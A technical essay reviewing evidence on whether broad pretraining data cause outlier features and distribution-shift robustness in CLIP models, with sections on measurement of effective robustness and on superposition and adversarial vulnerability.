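Crabbé and colleagues inferred from two observations that broad pretraining data produce outlier features. In their comparison, only zero-shot models had outlier features, and these models had typically been trained on datasets much larger and more diverse than ImageNet. Mingjie Sun's group had likewise found massive activations in transformers with broad pretraining data but not in those trained on ImageNet. Because earlier work had traced CLIP's robustness to its training data, Crabbé's group hypothesized that outlier features and robustness have the same root cause.

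The argument holds only if CLIP's outliers are the same phenomenon as those in other transformers, broad data produce them, and the property of the data that produces them also produces robustness. It is unclear how broad the data would have to be. The paper describes CLIP's datasets as typically several orders of magnitude larger and more diverse than ImageNet, but YFCC-15M and CC-12M have only about ten times as many images, and models trained on them still have outliers.

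### Whether the outliers are the same phenomenon

The two observations come from different parts of the network. Crabbé's group measured only the final output, but in the Llama and Qwen models that Shangwen Sun and colleagues examined, the massive activations disappear before that point. The outliers also differ greatly in size: the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B is about 13,000 times the median, whereas a single channel 18 times the typical size of the others would explain the highest kurtosis in the original CLIP study.

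Some language models do have outliers at the output, such as the rogue dimension in XLNet's last layer. These resemble CLIP's outliers more closely, but relying on them weakens the argument in another way. The evidence about transformers trained on ImageNet concerns massive activations, so we can infer little from it about whether such models would have outliers like XLNet's.

In a CLIP Vision Transformer, a final matrix maps the channels of the residual stream to a different set of output channels. If a residual channel has a value of 60, the matrix multiplies its column for that channel by 60 and adds the result to the output. This spreads the 60 over all output channels unless one entry dominates the column. A massive activation that persisted to the last block would therefore not by itself explain an outlier in the output.

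CLIP's ResNets don't show that outlier features can arise without any transformer component, although Crabbé and colleagues present them as the first case outside language models and transformers. These ResNets end in softmax attention pooling, and the measured vector is the output of that layer. The supervised ResNets show that attention pooling alone is not sufficient to produce outliers, but it could still be necessary. Testing this would require training a CLIP ResNet that ends in ordinary averaging.

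The pooling layer has no residual stream to add to, and an output near zero would be useless as an embedding. The usual explanation of attention sinks, that they let a head add almost nothing to the residual stream, therefore doesn't fit this layer well.

Outlier features more plausibly serve to rescale the embedding. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, which has much the same effect as RMSNorm. If 511 channels have size 1 and one has size 18, the large channel makes the others about 22% smaller after scaling. If that channel is the same in every class caption, the differences between the class scores also shrink by 22%. A large channel could therefore make the model less confident about an ambiguous image. However, the ImageNet-Captions models scale their embeddings the same way but have no outliers, and nobody has tested the idea.

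CLIP's outlier features, like those of language models, have high kurtosis, but there is no good evidence yet that the same mechanism causes both.

### Whether broad data produce outliers

ImageNet-Captions provides the most direct test of the effect of data. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. From 14.2 million ImageNet photographs, they kept the 463,622 that came from Flickr and belonged to the standard training set, then added the original titles, descriptions and tags. ResNet-50s trained on this dataset with CLIP's method have a kurtosis near 3, so CLIP's loss and architecture are not enough to produce outliers. The obvious remaining difference is the data.

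However, the comparison changes several things. YFCC-15M has 14.8 million pairs, 32 times as many as ImageNet-Captions, so a model making the same number of passes through the data would train for 32 times as many steps. In language models, outliers tend to strengthen during training. Crabbé and colleagues do not report matching the number of steps, and they ran this control on only one architecture.

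Their supervised ResNet-50 is partial evidence against the objection about training length. It had no outliers after 90 epochs in batches of 1,024, or about 113,000 steps, far more than Pythia-410m's largest channels took to settle. But it was trained on class labels instead of with CLIP's loss, and no known control combines that loss with narrow data and a long training run.

Fang and colleagues also trained NoCLIP, the exception that Crabbé's group reported in 2023. They first trained an encoder on the YFCC-15M images alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches an encoder to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same picture. They then kept only the images whose titles and descriptions named exactly one ImageNet class, and trained a classifier on these 1.7 million images. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP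 model trained on all of YFCC-15M. Training on broad image data thus made NoCLIP nearly as accurate as CLIP, but its kurtosis was only 3.4.

The next table combines these controls with the 2023 results for the other models. Effective robustness is in percentage points.

| Training data | Final training task | Effective robustness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Captions | Matching images with text | About 0 | Near 3 |
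| Broad image–text data | Matching images with text | 7 to 31 | 7.3 to 81.0 |
| ImageNet | Predicting class labels | 0 to 2 | 2.9 to 4.2 |
| YFCC-15M images (NoCLIP) | Predicting class labels | 4 | 3.4 |
| Broad image–text data, then ImageNet | Predicting class labels | 1 to 15 | 3.1 to 4.6 |

Outliers occur only where broad data and image–text training are combined, which suggests that the training task matters as well as the data. In NoCLIP, the SimCLR stage may have produced outliers that the classification stage then removed. Fine-tuning on ImageNet removes outliers within ten epochs. Learning to predict labels must have caused this by changing the channels relative to one another. Weight decay can't explain it, because at the settings Crabbé's group used, it would shrink the weights by only about 7% and would affect all channels alike. Measuring the kurtosis of NoCLIP's encoder before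 the classification stage would show whether broad images alone produce outliers.

Larger datasets don't consistently produce stronger outliers, although one might expect them to if data cause outliers. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, kurtosis rises from 10.9 to 25.2 in ViT-B/16 but falls from 19.5 to 12.1 in ViT-B/32. Models trained on OpenAI's data have far higher kurtosis than those trained on LAION-400M, which is about the same size. OpenAI's data may be more diverse, but the training recipe could also be responsible, because OpenAI trained its models separately from the LAION ones. Data might still determine whether outliers appear, while other factors set their size. The hypothesis would then survive, but it would no longer predict how kurtosis varies among robust models.

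Evidence from other vision models is also mixed. MAE's ViT-L has a channel with large activations even though it was trained only on ImageNet, while DINOv2's smallest model has no massive activations despite being trained on a much larger dataset.

Crabbé and colleagues describe the data as large and diverse "in comparison to the evaluation dataset", which suggests another explanation. Web data includes drawings, maps and screenshots as well as photographs, so a model trained on it may need a strong signal for "photograph". ImageNet's test images are nearly all photographs, so nearly all of them would produce that signal. A model trained only on ImageNet would not need it. If this is right, the large channel looks constant only because of the images used to measure it, and it should change markedly when CLIP processes screenshots or maps.

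### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

The evidence that more pretraining data causes robustness is stronger than the evidence that it causes outlier features. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori and colleagues found that most of the more accurate models with clear effective robustness on several shifted datasets had trained on much more data than ImageNet. But some models trained on more data had no effective robustness.

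Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, language during training, language in the test prompts, and the contrastive loss. To test the effect of size, they relied on earlier experiments in which training on random subsets of a dataset changed a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

To test whether language supervision improves robustness, they compared CLIP training with ordinary classification on the same ImageNet-Captions photographs. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's pretrained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Replacing the captions with "A photo of a" and the class name raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 50.5%, close to the ordinary classifier's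 48.7%, but again did not improve robustness.

The other two possible causes, contrastive training and the test prompts, also had little effect. Three contrastive methods that use images alone, including a later version of SimCLR, gave little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet. Over a hundred variations of the test prompts produced some apparent gains, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing in random guesses produced similar gains, because random guessing is no worse on shifted images than on ordinary ones. This left the distribution of the training data as the main cause.

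Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* by comparing 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models. They measured accuracy on photographs that were unusual in one of ten respects. The CLIP models were more robust than the ImageNet models for six of these, including colour, texture and shape, but less robust for unusual poses and partly visible objects. Models trained on LAION subsets of 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs followed the same trend, while models trained on OpenAI's data followed a different one.

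If robustness depends on the distribution of the data but not on its size, any common cause would have to be diversity or some other property of the distribution. For outliers, the effects of size and diversity haven't been separated, since ImageNet-Captions is both smaller and narrower than YFCC-15M. Training a CLIP model on a random subset of YFCC-15M with 463,622 pairs, the size of ImageNet-Captions, would separate them. The model should still show effective robustness, although its accuracy might be too low to measure this precisely. If it had no outliers even after a long training run, outliers and robustness would depend on different properties of the data.

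#### The case for captions and the loss

In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue that diverse images are not the only cause of robustness. They analysed a simplified problem in which cows nearly always stand on grass in the training data. Let $y = \pm 1$ be the class and $a = \pm 1$ the background. These agree with probability $p$ close to 1 in the training data but are unrelated in the test data. An image has a core feature $z_{\text{core}}$ with mean $y$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a background feature $z_{\text{bg}}$ that stays close to $a$. Cows look more varied than grass, so $\sigma$ is at least 1.

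A supervised classifier prefers the steadier background feature. Its test accuracy is at most 2/3, and at most 1/3 for images with the wrong background. In the CLIP-like model, the score for class $y'$ is approximately

$$y'\big[(1+\sigma^2)\,z_{\text{core}} + (2p-1)\,z_{\text{bg}}\big].$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $p$ close to 1, the core feature has a weight of 2 and the background has a weight of 1. For a cow on sand, the score is about $2z_{\text{core}} - 1$, which is positive when $z_{\text{core}}$ exceeds 0.5. Since $z_{\text{core}}$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, this happens 69% of the time. The average accuracy over both backgrounds is 81%, and no model could exceed 85%.

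The advantage depends on what is in the captions, because the core feature gets its extra weight from image and caption varying together. If every caption is just "cow", the weight drops to 1, the score for a cow on sand becomes $z_{\text{core}} - 1$, and accuracy on such images falls to 50%. Describing the grass in more detail in the captions makes no difference.

A second mechanism works across classes. Trees usually have green leaves, but a photograph of a wolf may have bare trees behind it. If the caption mentions the bare trees, the model can learn that trees need not be green. In the theory, this requires many classes. The theorem guarantees perfect test accuracy only above about 3,600 classes if the misleading feature is ten times as strong as the core feature and both are a third as strong in other classes. Captions and diverse data would then work together, and Fang's group could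 have missed the effect of captions because ImageNet-Captions covers only 999 classes.

The theory uses linear encoders and a linear version of CLIP's loss, so it needs experimental support. Xue and colleagues trained small networks on top of frozen pretrained encoders, using two captioned datasets. Training with CLIP's loss gave more effective robustness than supervised training, and replacing the captions with class labels reduced that robustness. But the CLIP-trained models were less accurate than the supervised ones on ordinary data and had similar accuracy on shifted data. The frozen encoders had also already learned from other data. These results make it plausible that captions contribute to robustness, but they don't overturn Fang's finding that changing the training distribution has a much larger effect. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described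 the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

#### Whether the robustness is partly an effect of measurement

Zhouxing Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that replacing ImageNet as the reference dataset for effective robustness can reverse which models look more robust. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models mostly did better on the shifted set at equal ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly did better at equal accuracy on a YFCC test set, so each group looked robust when the reference was unlike its own training data.

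Their alternative predicts shifted accuracy from both references at once:

$$\operatorname{logit}(A_S) \approx w_1\operatorname{logit}(A_1) + w_2\operatorname{logit}(A_2) + b.$$

Models trained on ImageNet appeared 3.9 points more robust on one shifted version of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, when CIFAR-10 was the only reference. The gap shrank to 0.6 points when both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were references. Zhouxing Shi's group reports that CLIP's gains also diminish under this measure.

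This offers a more mundane explanation of the same pattern than the common-cause hypothesis. A model that has never trained on ImageNet may look robust because ImageNet is the wrong reference for measuring its robustness, and it may show outliers because it hasn't had the ImageNet fine-tuning that would have removed them. Kurtosis and effective robustness would then rise together even if diverse data had produced no special ability. The ImageNet-Captions models also fit this explanation, since they trained on ImageNet photographs.

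CLIP might also do well on sketches and artworks because its training data contain similar images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing training images that were closer to the test sets than ImageNet's images are. The retrained models lost little accuracy and still generalized far better than ImageNet models of equal performance, so near-copies of the test images are not the main explanation. This experiment does not address Zhouxing Shi's objection, which is about the reference dataset, not overlap with the shifted datasets.

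### Outliers as a sign of robustness

Many fine-tuned models keep much of their robustness without outliers, so outliers are not necessary for robustness. Broad pretraining data could still cause both, because fine-tuning could remove the outliers while leaving part of the robustness.

If we applied the same random rotation to all of CLIP's image and caption embeddings, every cosine would stay the same, and so would every prediction and the effective robustness. But the kurtosis would drop to about 3. The concentration of a large value on one channel therefore can't contribute to robustness.

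In an appendix, Crabbé and colleagues extend the idea of an outlier feature from channels to directions. If two channels are both large, the projection onto the direction halfway between them is also large. Such an outlier remains when the embedding space is rotated, and it could affect predictions. Kurtosis is a poor way to find it because it responds only to alignment with channels. Scaling every embedding to length one and measuring the length of their average would show directly how much the images' embeddings have in common.

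The same point limits the use of kurtosis as a practical test. In language models, other optimizers can greatly reduce the alignment with channels without hurting performance. If this also holds for CLIP, a model trained with such an optimizer could be just as robust but have a kurtosis near 3, and a practitioner who relied on kurtosis would wrongly reject it.

In mixtures of zero-shot and fine-tuned weights from the OpenAI and LAION models, kurtosis falls steadily as the fine-tuned share rises, but accuracy on the shifted sets often peaks at an intermediate mixture, where it exceeds that of both original models. Someone choosing the model with the highest kurtosis would therefore pick the pure zero-shot model, even when a mixture is more accurate on shifted images.

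### Superposition and adversarial robustness

Research on superposition and robustness mostly concerns adversarial examples, inputs with a tiny, deliberately chosen change that fools the model, and not distribution shift.

Interference should matter much more for such attacks than for natural shifts, because many small changes are unlikely to line up in a natural shift. Suppose a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.03 each, and an attacker spreads a change of total length 1 evenly over those 100, so that each changes by 0.1. If the attacker chooses the signs so that all the effects add up, the false reading is $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.03 = 0.3$. With random signs, it is typically about 0.03.

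Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Making the features sparser increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, extending an earlier result by Elhage and colleagues. Vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse effect by training on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. This adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. In one example, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

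*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that adversarial training may reduce superposition by leaving networks with fewer features to represent. Adversarially trained toy networks drop more features, especially those with high interference, and the features they keep tend to lie in opposite pairs.

Gorton and Lewis also examined ImageNet classifiers trained against attacks of different strengths. They describe the classifiers as ResNet-18s but give layer widths of 256 to 2,048, which match a ResNet-50. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers better at the same sparsity, and Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition. They knew of no other explanation, but a network that represents less information would also be easier to reconstruct, even if none of its features overlapped. They could not change superposition directly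 in these networks, so the evidence that it causes vulnerability comes only from toy models. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* likewise concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

The same theory links adversarial robustness to monosemantic units, which respond to a single concept. Gorton and Lewis cite work in which adversarially trained networks had units that were easier to interpret, and they suggest that less superposition makes this possible. The CLIP results do not show such a pattern for robustness to distribution shift. OpenAI's ResNet-50 and the LAION-2B ViT-B/16 are both robust, although the ViT has about five times as many concepts per direction. The ImageNet-Captions model trained on titles has a number of concepts per direction between those two and is not robust.

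The 2023 claim that robust CLIP models encode more concepts doesn't contradict the toy models, where robust networks store fewer features, because the claim concerns natural shifts and the toy models concern adversarial attacks. Crabbé's group also withdrew the claim in 2024. They cite a study by Devillers and colleagues that found no gain in adversarial robustness from CLIP's embeddings compared with vision-only models, so CLIP can handle natural shifts better without resisting attacks better. More features could help with natural shifts by giving the model other cues when one fails, while also giving an attacker more ways to cause interference. Testing this would require measuring both kinds of robustness in models with different, known amounts of superposition.

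### Outliers and superposition as general properties of pretraining

Crabbé and colleagues argue that outlier features are more universal than researchers had thought. Similar patterns in language models, CLIP, DINOv2 and diffusion transformers give this view some support, since these models differ widely in data and training task. If the patterns have one explanation, researchers can combine evidence that no single field could easily produce. Language models have allowed detailed tests of the optimizer and the architecture, and image models make it easier to change the training data while keeping the same loss, as with ImageNet-Captions. With a shared explanation, methods for rounding or pruning language models with outliers might also work on image encoders.

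The case for a general account of superposition is mainly theoretical. In the toy models, superposition requires only that features are sparse and outnumber the dimensions, and broad data of any kind should contain many sparse features. Superposition is therefore reasonable to expect in most broadly pretrained networks, although concept counts do not establish that it occurs in CLIP.

The variety of the outlier examples weakens the evidence as well as strengthening it, because things that share the name "outlier" may have different mechanisms. The examples include constant values at a few tokens, channels that are large at most tokens, channels that vary with an image's noise level, and large values in a single output vector. Most of these networks also use softmax attention, normalization and an optimizer like Adam, so outliers could be widespread because of these shared design choices rather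 than large-scale pretraining.

Experiments in language models favour this second reading. Park's group trained a model on a trillion tokens with almost no outliers, so large-scale pretraining does not make them inevitable. Small models trained on children's stories had high kurtosis, so large and diverse data are not necessary either. Broad data may still be necessary for outliers in CLIP's output, but that would be a narrower claim about one layer, one family of models and one training method.
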